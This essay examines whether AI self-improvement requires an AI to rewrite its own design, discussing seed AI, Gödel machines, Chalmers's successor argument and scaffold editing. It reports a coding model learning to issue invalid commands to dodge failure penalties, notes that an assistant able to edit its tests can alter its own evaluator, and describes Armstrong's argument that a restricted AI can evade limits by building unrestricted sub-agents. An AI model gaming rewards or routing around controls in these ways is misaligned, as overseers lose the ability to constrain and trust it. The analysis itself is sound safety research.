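# Whether an AI Can Change Its Own Design, and Whether Self-Improvement Depends on It

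## What it means for an AI to change its own design

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps to make better AI, and each improvement raises the ability to make the next. It could happen within one program that rewrites itself, or across a series of separate systems, each helping to build the next. People have long disagreed about how much self-rewriting the process needs. One view is that a machine unable to rewrite its own architecture, the basic plan of how it works, stays at the intelligence its designers gave it. On that view, runaway improvement can begin only if the designers give the machine the power to upgrade itself. An example would be a "seed AI", the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an AI built from the start to improve itself by rewriting its own design.

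I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is the classic statement of the idea that machines could design ever better machines. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added the proviso, quoted by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), spelled out the reasoning behind the explosion. If people designed the machine, and it designs machines better than people do, then it can design one better than itself, and so can the next. None of this requires a program to edit its own code.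 Sienicki and Sienicki, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), read Good as describing a feedback process in technological development.

### The parts of an AI system

Today's AI systems are built around a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. Numbers called weights record those strengths. In a new network, the weights hold nothing useful. Training adjusts them whenever the network makes mistakes, and the final weights store what the network has learned.

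A network's architecture is the plan of what kinds of parts it has and how they connect. Most leading models use the same one, the transformer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the transformer's main device, "attention", as a mechanism that helps the model focus on the most relevant parts of its input. Engineers settle the architecture before training starts, and ordinary training does not change it.

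Training begins with pre-training, in which the network processes billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the network for particular uses, often by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The training code is ordinary software, separate from the model it produces.

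A trained model only turns inputs into outputs. Developers wrap it in a scaffold of prompts, tools, memory and tests, with a control loop that calls the model repeatedly until a task is done. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, call the scaffold a "harness" and treat an AI agent as a model plus a harness working in some environment.

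*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) counts the hardware beneath a self-improving system as part of its state, along with its weights, stored memories and tools. More hardware improves almost any system, but the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, doesn't count adding memory chips as recursive improvement, because it doesn't make the system better at improving itself. To qualify, the system would have to engineer a faster type of memory.

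In ordinary use, a model is frozen, meaning that none of its weights change. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls large language models "fundamentally static" in this sense. A frozen model can still behave differently from one day to the next, because its output depends on its input text as well as its weights.

### Learning, self-modification and succession

Discussions of self-improvement often treat three different processes as one. The first is learning within a design, as in training, where experience changes the weights through a procedure that someone has specified, but the architecture and the procedure stay the same. The second is self-modification, in which a system deliberately changes its own scaffold, weights, architecture or training process. The third is succession, in which a system builds a separate new system and remains unchanged itself.

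The line between learning and self-modification is blurry because both can change a model's weights. A model learns when engineers schedule another round of training, but if the system picks the data and starts the run in order to change itself, that is self-modification, even though the weights may change in the same way. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, a 2026 paper on recursive self-improvement, therefore sorts systems by who forms the change: the agent itself, a separate "teacher" that works from the agent's records, or both together.

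There is also no sharp line between self-modification and building a successor. Yampolskiy points out that a program that keeps improving itself may end up replacing most of its source code, and asks what "self" would then refer to. He suggests that such a program is really trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. If he is right, the only difference between a program rewriting itself and building a successor can be whether the old copy is kept running.

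Nor does self-modification have to improve anything. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code to escape detection, and the underlying algorithm stays the same.

### A coding assistant with widening permissions

Suppose a company runs a coding assistant, a frozen language model in a scaffold that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. At first its permissions cover only the customer's project. It drafts a function, runs the tests, gets an error and repairs the draft. This improves the function but leaves the assistant unchanged. Liu and colleagues don't count a revised answer as a lasting improvement of the agent unless something reusable changes along with it.

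**Its notes.** The company now lets the assistant keep a file of notes on how to work, as some real products do. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool Claude Code, every session begins with a fresh context window (the text the model has before it). The software then loads instructions that people have written and notes that Claude has written from their corrections and preferences. A new note therefore carries over to later sessions. It changes only the text the model reads before it begins, not the weights or tools, so notes are a fairly weak way to change how the assistant works. Claude treats them as context and may fail to follow them, so Anthropic tells users who must block an action to do it in the surrounding software. It also advises keeping each file of written instructions under 200 lines, because the model follows longer files less well.

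Next, the assistant may edit its **scaffold**, the software around the model. For example, it might add a tool that searches the whole codebase and a loop that drafts three solutions and keeps the one that passes the most tests. The change takes effect as soon as the program loads the new code, perhaps seconds later. Every task after that runs differently, although the weights are the same. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) counts this as "recursive self-design", even without changes to the weights, provided that an AI-driven process proposes the changes and later rounds can start from the versions it retains. Researchers have already built programs that edit their own scaffolds.

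This permission needs careful drafting because the scaffold includes the tests. An assistant allowed to edit the tests can change its own evaluator, which is the test or judge that determines whether a proposed change is kept.

The company then lets the assistant change its weights by setting up further training on examples from its own past work. The running copy does not change during training. Training produces a new set of weights, called a checkpoint, which takes effect when a person or program puts it into service.

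*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, can update its model Composer in about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) from users' sessions with Composer, turns the users' responses into reward signals and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the updated model and deploys it if nothing has got significantly worse. Cursor's engineers built this process, and Composer does not direct it. A research system called SEAL comes closer to self-modification in one respect, because the model itself generates the material used to update its weights.

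Changes to weights are also harder to inspect. A person can read a note or a code edit, but nobody can read an update to all of a model's weights the same way, and such an update can introduce habits that no one planned. At one point, Cursor's engineers discarded training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it was then not penalized for failing. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

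**The code that trains the next model.** Last, the company gives the assistant access to its training code. The assistant can now change the mix of data, the rewards and, for the first time, the architecture, including the number and kind of layers. These edits don't change the assistant's own weights or architecture. They take effect only in a successor, after somebody has paid for a training run and the run has finished, which takes weeks or months for a leading model. Weights trained for one architecture generally don't fit another, so at present a new architecture usually means a new model.

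How deep a change goes is separate from how much of it the system directs, so these permissions don't form a scale of increasing independence. Gong and colleagues distinguish three dimensions: how long a change lasts, what it can affect, and how much of the loop the system runs without outside help. They add that these need not increase together. For example, Claude writes its own notes in Claude Code, though they change very little of the system. Cursor's retraining affects every weight in the model, but people built the process and chose its rewards.

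### The premise as an argument

With the parts named, the old premise can stand as four steps:

1. A system's design sets its intelligence.
2. Its designers fixed that design.
3. The system cannot alter the design.
4. So its intelligence stays where the designers left it.

The claim about runaway growth follows from the claim that an AI's intelligence is fixed. On that view, its intelligence could grow only if the AI were granted upgrade powers, meaning permissions and resources to change itself or to build successors. "Cannot" could mean either that an AI lacks the skill to change itself or that it lacks permission. A capable coding assistant, for example, may lack only the permission to edit its scaffold.

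The argument needs "design" to mean the same thing in every step. If it means the architecture, the third step holds, because the coding assistant never alters its own architecture, even with access to the training code. But the claim that design sets intelligence then has a problem. A network has the same architecture before and after training, yet it produces gibberish before and working software after, so architecture alone cannot determine the level a system reaches. A defender of the premise can reply that architecture might still set a ceiling, the highest level the system can reach without a change of architecture.

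If "design" instead covers the whole system, including its weights, scaffold and notes, it is much more plausible that design determines intelligence, at least for given hardware. But an assistant with permission to edit its scaffold changes its own design when it does so, so the third step is false for that assistant.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) takes an intermediate position, treating agentic coding as a setting where a system may rewrite its scaffold but not its weights. It assumes that any set of weights has a maximum quality that no scaffold within the model's reach can exceed. It concludes that unbounded improvement requires new weights or a new architecture, along with an evaluation that also develops. This is close to the old premise, except that changing the weights also counts as changing the design. The paper also warns against taking frozen weights as proof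 that a system's gains will level off predictably.

The field's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse one sense with another. Gao and colleagues use "architecture" for the control flow of an agent system, which is part of the scaffold as defined here. An agent that "evolves its architecture" in their sense may have edited a few files of ordinary code without changing any connection in the network.

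The meaning of "intelligence" is also unsettled. Chalmers notes that the argument for an intelligence explosion assumes a single property that can be compared across systems, and he adopts that assumption for simplicity. He excludes speed, so a machine that gives the same answers in half the time is faster but no more intelligent. In practice, according to Yampolskiy, it is hard to say whether a new version of a general-purpose program is an improvement at all, because it may gain in one area and lose in another. After the coding assistant edits its scaffold, it may fix many more bugs with the same weights. Its intelligence has then risen if intelligence means what the whole system gets done, but not if it means what the model can do from a bare prompt.

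A runaway depends on something narrower than either, namely skill at producing the next improvement. Liu and colleagues write one round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

where Xₖ is whatever part of version k is up for change, Φₖ is the feedback on how it performed, and Iₖ is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. If X is the notes or the weights and I stays the same every time, the system may get better for years under an improver that never does. Improvement becomes recursive when I is itself among the things that change for the better. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses much the same test: whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next one. A coding assistant is an unusual case here, because editing a scaffold is itself a coding task, so an assistant that gets better at its job could also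 get better at editing itself. It might equally get better at fixing customers' bugs and no better at that.

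## The case that a machine must rewrite itself to outgrow its designers

The best argument for the old premise is that an AI able to rewrite itself could change the mechanism that improves it. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) divides any process of improvement into an improver, which makes the changes, and a "content base", the stock of things it works on. Evolution and human culture have both enriched their content base enormously, while the improver stayed roughly constant. Anna Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky also worked, said that when an AI of this kind improves itself, "it improves the thing that does the improving". Such an AI would be a new kind of process, and past growth would be a poor guide to it.

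### Evolution, culture and the unrewritten brain

Natural selection has produced more complex organisms over time, because each adaptation can make others possible, but the process itself has hardly changed. Organisms still vary, some leave more offspring, and their genes spread. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* names a few exceptions, including cells, DNA and sexual reproduction, which changed how evolution itself operates. These changes are so rare and so powerful that biologists use them to divide the history of life into stages.

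This blind procedure cannot easily make two changes that are harmful separately but beneficial together. Yudkowsky's example is the genetic code, in which 64 three-letter units of DNA, called codons, stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Reassigning a spare codon to a new amino acid would widen the range of possible proteins, but it would also corrupt the existing proteins that rely on that codon unless millions of other changes happened at the same moment. People routinely plan coordinated changes, so an intelligent improver can reach designs that a blind one cannot. This is part of the reason for wanting an intelligence to do the redesigning.

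In culture, the content base is knowledge and the improver is the human brain. Knowledge makes more knowledge easier to get, so culture accelerates. But the brain has the same basic parts it had when people invented farming. Learning alters the connections between neurons, but not the evolved machinery that does the learning. People have also invented better ways to think, above all science, but these reach the brain only from outside. Yudkowsky remarks that working out Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, did not make its discoverer reason that way.

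Yudkowsky calls evolution and culture "weakly self-improving" because gains in content build on earlier gains, while the improver itself does not change. In a "strongly self-improving" process, the gains also make the improver more intelligent.

### Closing the loop

Yudkowsky proposed seed AI as a strongly self-improving process, and his *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) gives a simple case. An AI is asked to write a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming task, except that the AI uses X for its own memory. If the AI finds a better algorithm, it can install it and use the improved memory on every later task, including improving itself again. A neuroscientist who discovered a better way for the brain to store memories would have no way to install it.

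One such change might lead nowhere, but the 2002 paper describes how the gains could build up. Once an AI has improved one of its components, it is partly responsible for that component's design, so anything that makes the AI smarter may let it improve the component again. Suppose the better memory makes it a better programmer, and it then notices a flaw in its planning code that it had missed before. Fixing the flaw may help it find a further improvement to the memory algorithm. If the AI is responsible for only a few small parts of itself, these secondary gains will be small too. Yudkowsky compares the process to climbing a ladder and asks whether each rung reveals enough new improvements to reach the next.

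A machine therefore needs more than permission to rewrite itself, and the view's defenders never claimed otherwise. An optimising compiler, which translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster, can process its own code and gain a single boost of perhaps 50%, but repeating the process brings no further gain. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could modify its own rules of thumb, including its rules for finding new rules. It made some useful changes to itself and then stalled. Yudkowsky expected a young seed AI to stall as well if left alone, so its programmers would do nearly all the work at first. The AI would begin with small parts of itself, using clear measures of success that the programmers supplied.

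The 2002 paper sorts the AI's contribution into four stages:

1. It applies a fixed set of routines until they have nothing left to improve.
2. It can search for more improvements, but needs exponentially more computing for each equal gain.
3. It always has many possible improvements in view, though only the programmers' changes open up new kinds of design.
4. Its own changes sometimes open up new kinds of design.

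Open-ended self-improvement would lie beyond the fourth stage, where progress could continue without the programmers. Yudkowsky said that nobody knew where that point was.

On this account, self-improvement depends heavily on an AI's design as well as its access to its own code. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *recursive self improvement* predicts that self-improvement would be harder for systems not built for it, such as neural networks. By this standard, today's leading systems are unpromising candidates for self-improvement, because they are neural networks and nobody designed their weights to be legible to the systems that run on them.

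Lenat drew a different lesson from EURISKO. He concluded, according to the economist Robin Hanson in *I Heart Cyc* (2008), that architecture is overrated and that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. He then led Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson pointed out that if Lenat was right, an explosion driven by changes in architecture is less plausible. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the chimpanzee, which shares about 95% of human DNA and much of the brain's structure. A trainer can get a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris" and "France" in the right order, but nobody can explain to it that Paris is the capital of France, and more facts would not help. This is good evidence that the design of a brain can matter more than its stock of facts, but much weaker evidence that large gains remain above the human level or that an AI could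 find them by studying its own code.

### Progress with unchanged brains

People went from stone tools to computers with more or less the same brain. If they could make that much progress without changing their brains, it is not obvious why an AI would need to change its own design. Yudkowsky often heard a version of this objection from people who said humanity was already improving itself recursively.

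His reply starts with a distinction. Farming improved human thinking indirectly, by feeding more people who could specialise in inventing things. It did not rewrite anybody's neural circuitry. He then turns the objection around: if constant brains produced accelerating progress, brains that improved along with everything else should produce something faster still. His illustration is a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $30 after three years, and the total grows in a straight line,

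y = mt

where m is the yearly payment and t the number of years. An owner who reinvests the interest earns interest on that as well, so the rate of growth depends on the amount so far:

dy/dt = my

If y starts at 1, the solution is the exponential y = eᵐᵗ, where m is the interest rate. At 10% a year, $100 earns $500 in interest over fifty years if the interest is spent each year, and about $11,600 if it is reinvested.

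The comparison is loose because culture also builds on its own gains. Discoveries help people make more discoveries, and Yudkowsky describes the growth of knowledge as roughly exponential. But as Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, farming, science and computers all brought gains without letting people enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the brain's algorithms. An AI could put its gains into all three kinds of improvement.

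Computers seem to be a partial exception, since people use them to think. In *Recursion, Magic*, another of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky replied that only "reinvestable improvement" counts, the kind that goes into better tools for making still better tools. An example is a programming language that helps someone write a better one, as opposed to a spreadsheet that speeds up office work. But he doubted that computer science would be far behind today if nobody had invented the mouse.

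This reply deals with one form of the objection. Nothing in human history has had the extra loop, so historical growth rates cannot show whether a machine with the loop would keep to them or exceed them. The bond pays the same rate of interest however much its owner reinvests, but people dispute whether the returns on improving a mind hold up in this way. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could solve such equations to describe a real self-improving AI, and he called the comparison with evolution "mere analogic reasoning". His 2013 paper also sets out a rival view, which he attributes roughly to Hanson. The world economy is already full of clever agents reinvesting their discoveries, and it grows at a steady exponential rate. On that view, there is no reason to expect an explosion if machines replace some of the agents, and a single AI would contribute little beside seven billion people.

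### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The name honours the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how statements in a formal system can refer to themselves. A lecture for Serious Science presents Gödel machines as a way to make precise I. J. Good's informal remarks about an intelligence explosion.

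The machine starts with two pieces of software. One is an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world and may be quite bad at it. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites of the whole program. The designers also supply a goal in the form of a utility function, a formula that scores how well things are going. A typical choice is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

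u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

In this formula, s is the machine's internal state, including all its software, and Env is the state of its environment. r(now) is the reward at the current time step, T is the machine's last time step, and E is the expected value given the information available to the machine.

The designers write a set of axioms into the initial program, and the searcher may treat them as true. Some axioms describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory. Others cover the costs and rewards of actions, the known facts about the environment, the rules of probability and the utility function. The axioms also describe the initial program, including the part that contains the axioms. Schmidhuber points out that this is possible because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.

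The searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques, each of which builds a proof line by line and may propose a replacement program. To keep invalid steps out of the proof, a technique can add only an axiom, a consequence of earlier lines, or an observed fact about the machine's memory. Nobody knows beforehand which techniques will succeed, so the searcher divides its time according to a starting probability P(w) for each technique w, usually higher for shorter programs. In round i it gives w at most 2ⁱP(w) steps. This limit doubles every round, so a technique that runs out of time can run longer in the next round.

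**The switch.** The searcher is looking for a proof of one particular kind of statement:

u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the proof and preparing the switch both take time. If the searcher finds such a proof before t₁, it changes one bit in memory from 0 to 1 and transfers control to the replacement program. The replacement can overwrite anything in the software, including the proof searcher.

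Some of these proofs could be easy. Suppose a rewrite would make one routine in the searcher run twice as fast. The machine only has to prove whether its expected lifetime reward is larger with the change or without it, which doesn't require calculating either value. The few steps it takes to install the faster routine are negligible over a long lifetime.

Schmidhuber proved that each such rewrite is "globally optimal" in the sense that making it is better than waiting for a later one. If the machine does not switch, its present program keeps searching, so the value of not switching already includes the value of any better rewrite the program would find later. If waiting were better, the required inequality would be false, and the theorem assumes axioms consistent enough that the machine could not prove it. The same reasoning covers rewrites of rewrites, because a proof that switching is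 better must count the switch's effects on every later change.

"Optimal" is relative to the utility function, the axioms, the initial searcher and the available resources. A machine with a different searcher might find a better program sooner. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will become more intelligent. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible. In such an environment, a Gödel machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. In a different environment, it might prove that it should spend ten years of a hundred-year life building faster hardware.

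### Improvements the machine cannot prove

Gödel's work also sets a limit on the machine. Any consistent formal system of this kind that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If "this rewrite would be useful" is one of them, the machine will never make the rewrite, even with unlimited computing power. Even when a proof exists, it may be too long to find with the time and memory available.

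In both cases the machine does not make the improvement, because only a proof can set the bit that starts the switch. It cannot run the new program for a week as a test. The theorem's guarantee depends on this restriction. A machine that switched without a proof could destroy its own searcher or replace itself with a program that fails years later, and the theorem would not rule that out.

Schmidhuber was untroubled by this, since humans "cannot do much either" when no proof exists. That seems wrong, because engineers rarely prove that a change will be useful over a machine's whole future. They try it and keep it if the results are good. Schmidhuber's own earlier "success-story algorithm" worked similarly. It let a learning program modify itself and undid modifications that had not been followed by a lasting rise in reward. It offered no proof of optimality, but it could benefit from changes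 that nobody knew how to justify in advance. The later Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on tests instead of proofs.

Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, object that the Gödel machine remains bound to whatever follows from its starting axioms, because those axioms must certify every rewrite. This is a little too strong, because the machine can enter observations into its proofs and so learn facts its designers never knew. But it can draw conclusions from those facts only by rules the designers supplied, or by rules it has justified using those rules. Even with full permission to rewrite itself, the machine still depends on its designers' choices, since a poor set of axioms could leave it running its original software permanently.

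### Speed and limits

Schmidhuber's comparison with earlier designs helps to separate two claims in the old premise, that a fixed improver is slow and that it sets a limit. Marcus Hutter's HSEARCH is a theoretical program that also searches through proofs, looking for fast ways to solve a well-defined problem. Although its searcher can never change, HSEARCH is nearly as fast as the fastest program that provably solves the problem, apart from a fixed delay that does not grow with the size of the input. But Schmidhuber says that the hidden slowdowns in such systems are typically far greater than a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. HSEARCH can never reduce its own slowdown, whereas a Gödel machine could if it found the necessary proof.

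HSEARCH is narrower than a Gödel machine, because it cannot maximise expected reward. But it can in principle solve well-defined problems, such as finding the factors of a number, without ever rewriting itself. In practice it would take astronomically long. A defender of the premise can fairly say that for any machine with a finite life, being slow enough amounts to having a limit. But this limit depends on the time and computing power available, and a fixed design with a shorter delay could still achieve a great deal.

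Yudkowsky's argument is also mainly about speed. He thought that an AI able to rewrite itself would either improve explosively or barely improve at all, because steady progress in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He was more guarded in 2002, when he wrote that human culture gives no reason to expect strong self-improvement to be at least exponential in its early stages or at most exponential later.

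Yudkowsky's history of evolution is evidence against the idea that a fixed design cannot surpass its designer. Natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, but a human programmer, whose brain it built, can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. People became far better designers than the process that made them, without rewriting their brains. One could object that natural selection is easy to surpass because it has no intelligence, but the example still shows that a mind can be much more capable than its designer while staying exactly as the designer left it. A machine with a fixed design could also have some of the advantages Yudkowsky lists for AI, such as running on far more hardware or carrying out long chains of simple steps much faster than neurons can.

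In Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, too, an AI can count as self-improving without editing its own code. It can write a successor or an entirely new AI, build a better chip factory, or earn money to buy more computing time. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research organisation Forethought, uses "recursive self-improvement" just as broadly, and includes cases where humans still do almost all the work.

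## The case that self-improvement does not need self-rewriting

A machine that cannot rewrite itself may still be able to build a better machine. Chalmers's 2010 argument for an intelligence explosion relies on this possibility throughout. He distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence: AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

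### Machines that build better machines

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people made the AI in the first place. Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if it is easy to improve and improving it yields more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, since better sex does not produce cleverer babies. Nor is brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning does look extendible. If a learning algorithm has produced a human-level system, its developers can probably improve the algorithm or train for longer. The extension argument is:

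1. If there is AI, an extendible method will produce it.
2. If an extendible method produces it, people will soon be able to extend the method.
3. Extending the method will yield an AI+.
4. So if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, absent "defeaters".

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a ban or unwillingness. Steps 2 and 3 follow from the definition of "extendible", so the argument depends on step 1. Chalmers argues that step 1 holds even if brain emulation comes first, because emulated researchers on fast hardware could help find an extendible method. An emulated researcher that does not know how to improve its own wiring, and is not allowed to change it, might still devise a learning algorithm that produces something smarter.

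The step from AI+ to AI++ is the amplification argument. Call the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator, which may be human, AI₀. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Each later machine, AIₙ₊₁, is by definition one that AIₙ creates and that is more intelligent than AIₙ by at least δ. Then:

1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. For every n > 0, if there is an AIₙ, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
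3. If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++.
4. So if there is AI+, there will be AI++, absent defeaters.

Step 3 could fail if the increases never added up to very much. Chalmers avoids this by treating δ as a ratio. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its creator, 49 steps multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. Step 2 is the crucial one. AI₀ created a machine smarter than itself by δ, and AI₁ is a better designer than AI₀, so AI₁ should be able to do at least as well. This assumes that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, which is open to dispute.

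None of these steps requires self-rewriting. AI₁ and every machine after it could be frozen models with no access to their own weights, provided each can design the next. Chalmers mentions self-modification only as an alternative, when he notes that the process might start below human level, with a system able "to improve itself or to design further systems".

Seed AI seemed special because the improver itself gets better. This also happens in a chain of successors, where each designer is more intelligent than the one before, even though no individual machine changes. Self-rewriting might still be much faster, since training a successor can take months.

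The chain can also start with people, who cannot rewrite their own brains. If that inability kept a mind from creating anything smarter than itself, people could never build an AI+. Anyone who worries that people will build a seed AI and lose control of it already accepts that a mind with a fixed design can create something that outgrows it.

### Routes around a locked program

The old premise suggests that keeping an AI away from its own source code would be a simple safeguard. In July 2015 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued against relying on this in *Self-improvement without self-modification*, a post on LessWrong. He argued that an AI does not need access to all its code to improve itself, because it can create sub-agents (other programs that pursue its goals) or change some parts of itself while the rest stay locked. A coding assistant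 that can edit its scaffold but not its weights is an example of the second case.

Sub-agents are the more general route, because they need not inherit the restrictions on their maker. Armstrong's *The subagent problem is really hard*, from September 2015, gives the example of an AI that must achieve some goal within a fixed number of computer cycles. It could spend those cycles writing a second program that pursues the same goal with no limit on cycles. An AI banned from modifying itself could likewise obey the ban while writing a new program that is free to modify itself.

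A ban on sub-agents is also hard to define. Armstrong asks whether a corporation counts as one, or an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. His best definition was a reactive intelligence that can plan, but an AI could still build sub-agents that did not "react" in the definition's sense.

One reader objected that people, though powerful minds, find it very hard to build agents that pursue human goals. This is a fair point about how much skill it takes to build sub-agents, but a system that is bad at designing AI won't get far by rewriting itself either.

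Two programs could improve each other without either being able to change itself. *Is there a recursive self improvement hierarchy*, another forum post, compares this to two functions, f and g, that only call each other. Neither calls itself, but running either one starts an endless loop. Similarly, one AI might adjust a second because it uses the second for some task, while the second adjusts the first for some other reason. Someone who checked each program separately would find no self-modification.

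The post treats an AI that rewrites its source code as just one special case, and a poorly defined one, because many programming languages blur the line between code and data. A program may store its goals and some of its methods as data, which it changes in the course of ordinary work. A commenter suggested measuring how freely an AI can take on a new way of working. Even a person with a long enough paper tape can carry out any program by hand, so the question is how much time is lost:

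emulation penalty = (time the AI needs to emulate a program) / (time the program takes when run directly)

The commenter would take the worst penalty over all programs. An AI that can write and run low-level machine instructions has a penalty of 1. One restricted to a higher-level language might have a penalty of 10 to 100, and one that has to use paper tape would have one in the billions. A one-second calculation takes ten seconds with a penalty of ten, but more than thirty years with a penalty of a billion, which effectively prohibits it. Whether a locked program is seriously handicapped therefore depends on what else it can run.

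In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that self-transforming agents have no natural role in recursive improvement. AI advances through research and development, which consists of loosely connected tasks such as devising training algorithms, searching for architectures and designing chips. None of these tasks requires a general intelligence. Separate programs could take over one task after another, and AI would improve faster and faster without any program modifying itself.

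Drexler also gives an engineering reason to expect this. A developer can collect data from many running copies of a system, train one improved version centrally, test it and replace all the copies with it. That is usually better than letting each copy modify itself, and it is roughly how Cursor updates Composer. He worried that the focus on self-improving agents had made people complacent, because anyone who thought such agents were far off could conclude that an intelligence explosion was far off too.

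This is a convincing argument that self-rewriting is unnecessary, but a less convincing one that it has no natural place, because a general coding model can already do many of the tasks on Drexler's list, and the software it can work on includes its own scaffold.

### Improvement at several levels

Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, sorts the ways an AI could improve by what changes. Most of them leave its code alone:

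| What changes | Examples | Must the AI rewrite its own code? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | More computers, specialised chips | No |
| Learning | Reading, experiments, practice against copies of itself | No |
| Code | Faster routines, a new architecture, a new core | Yes, except when it only adds separate programs |
| Goals | New subgoals, a new reading of the main goal | Not necessarily |
| Outside resources | Money, allies, a hired programmer | No |
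| Number of AIs | Copies, simpler helper programs, organisations of copies | No |

Turchin expects diminishing returns at each level. He estimates that faster processors would at first give a gain of no more than two to five times, though specialised chips might give 100 to 1,000 times. But he counts about thirty sublevels and thinks gains at different sublevels could multiply. For example, thirty improvements of 20% each would make a system about 237 times better if they multiply, but seven times better if they add. Turchin concludes that an AI could reach a mild form of superintelligence without recursive self-improvement.

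His best example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind that surpassed the best human players through learning alone, after several hours of practice against itself. But a board game has exact rules and a clear winner, so AlphaZero's success does not show that practice would work as well in science or politics. Turchin's figures are guesses, and the case for multiplying them is weak because the thirty sublevels are unlikely to be independent. For example, an AI that uses its extra chips to run more copies of itself can't use the same chips for a longer training run.

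He still calls self-rewriting "the Holy Grail of recursive self-improvement" and lists access to source code among the necessary conditions for a seed AI. He thinks the most effective change would be to the "master algorithm", the main principle by which a system processes information. That would also be among the most dangerous changes for the AI itself, so he expects AIs to prefer gradual improvements. On this account, self-rewriting is the most powerful route to greater intelligence, but an AI could become much more intelligent without it.

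### Dangerous before it improves itself

Some of the people most associated with seed AI now think that self-improvement may come late. Soares and Bensinger's June 2022 post, *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, responds to critics who asked why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) had spent so much time on the subject.

They answer that the argument was meant for people who doubted that AI could go far beyond the human level, or who thought it would do so at an ordinary pace. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, expected computing power to keep growing at its usual rate even after AIs joined the research. The important conclusion against such views was that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly leave people behind. Seed AI was one way this could happen. Yudkowsky had thought it the most likely way in the early 2000s, when no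 approach to AI worked very well and it seemed that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Anyone who did understand it could write a small, clean program and leave it to improve itself.

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, changed this picture by producing capable systems that nobody understands in detail. Soares and Bensinger say the big lesson of the decade was that people might "fumble their way" to an AI with drastic powers before it does much self-improvement. If the AI's mind is complicated and messy, it might work out how to kill everyone with nanotechnology before it works out how to improve itself. They still think the first general AIs might get a big boost from studying their own architecture, and regard the original argument as sound. That argument is about what a sufficiently smart AI would eventually do, so it is consistent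 with an AI becoming dangerous before then.

A reviewer of the post disputed its history, saying that the Singularity Institute had intended to build a seed AI. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky jokingly called it the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". The reviewer seems right that seed AI was more than a debating point, but that does not affect whether the post's argument is valid.

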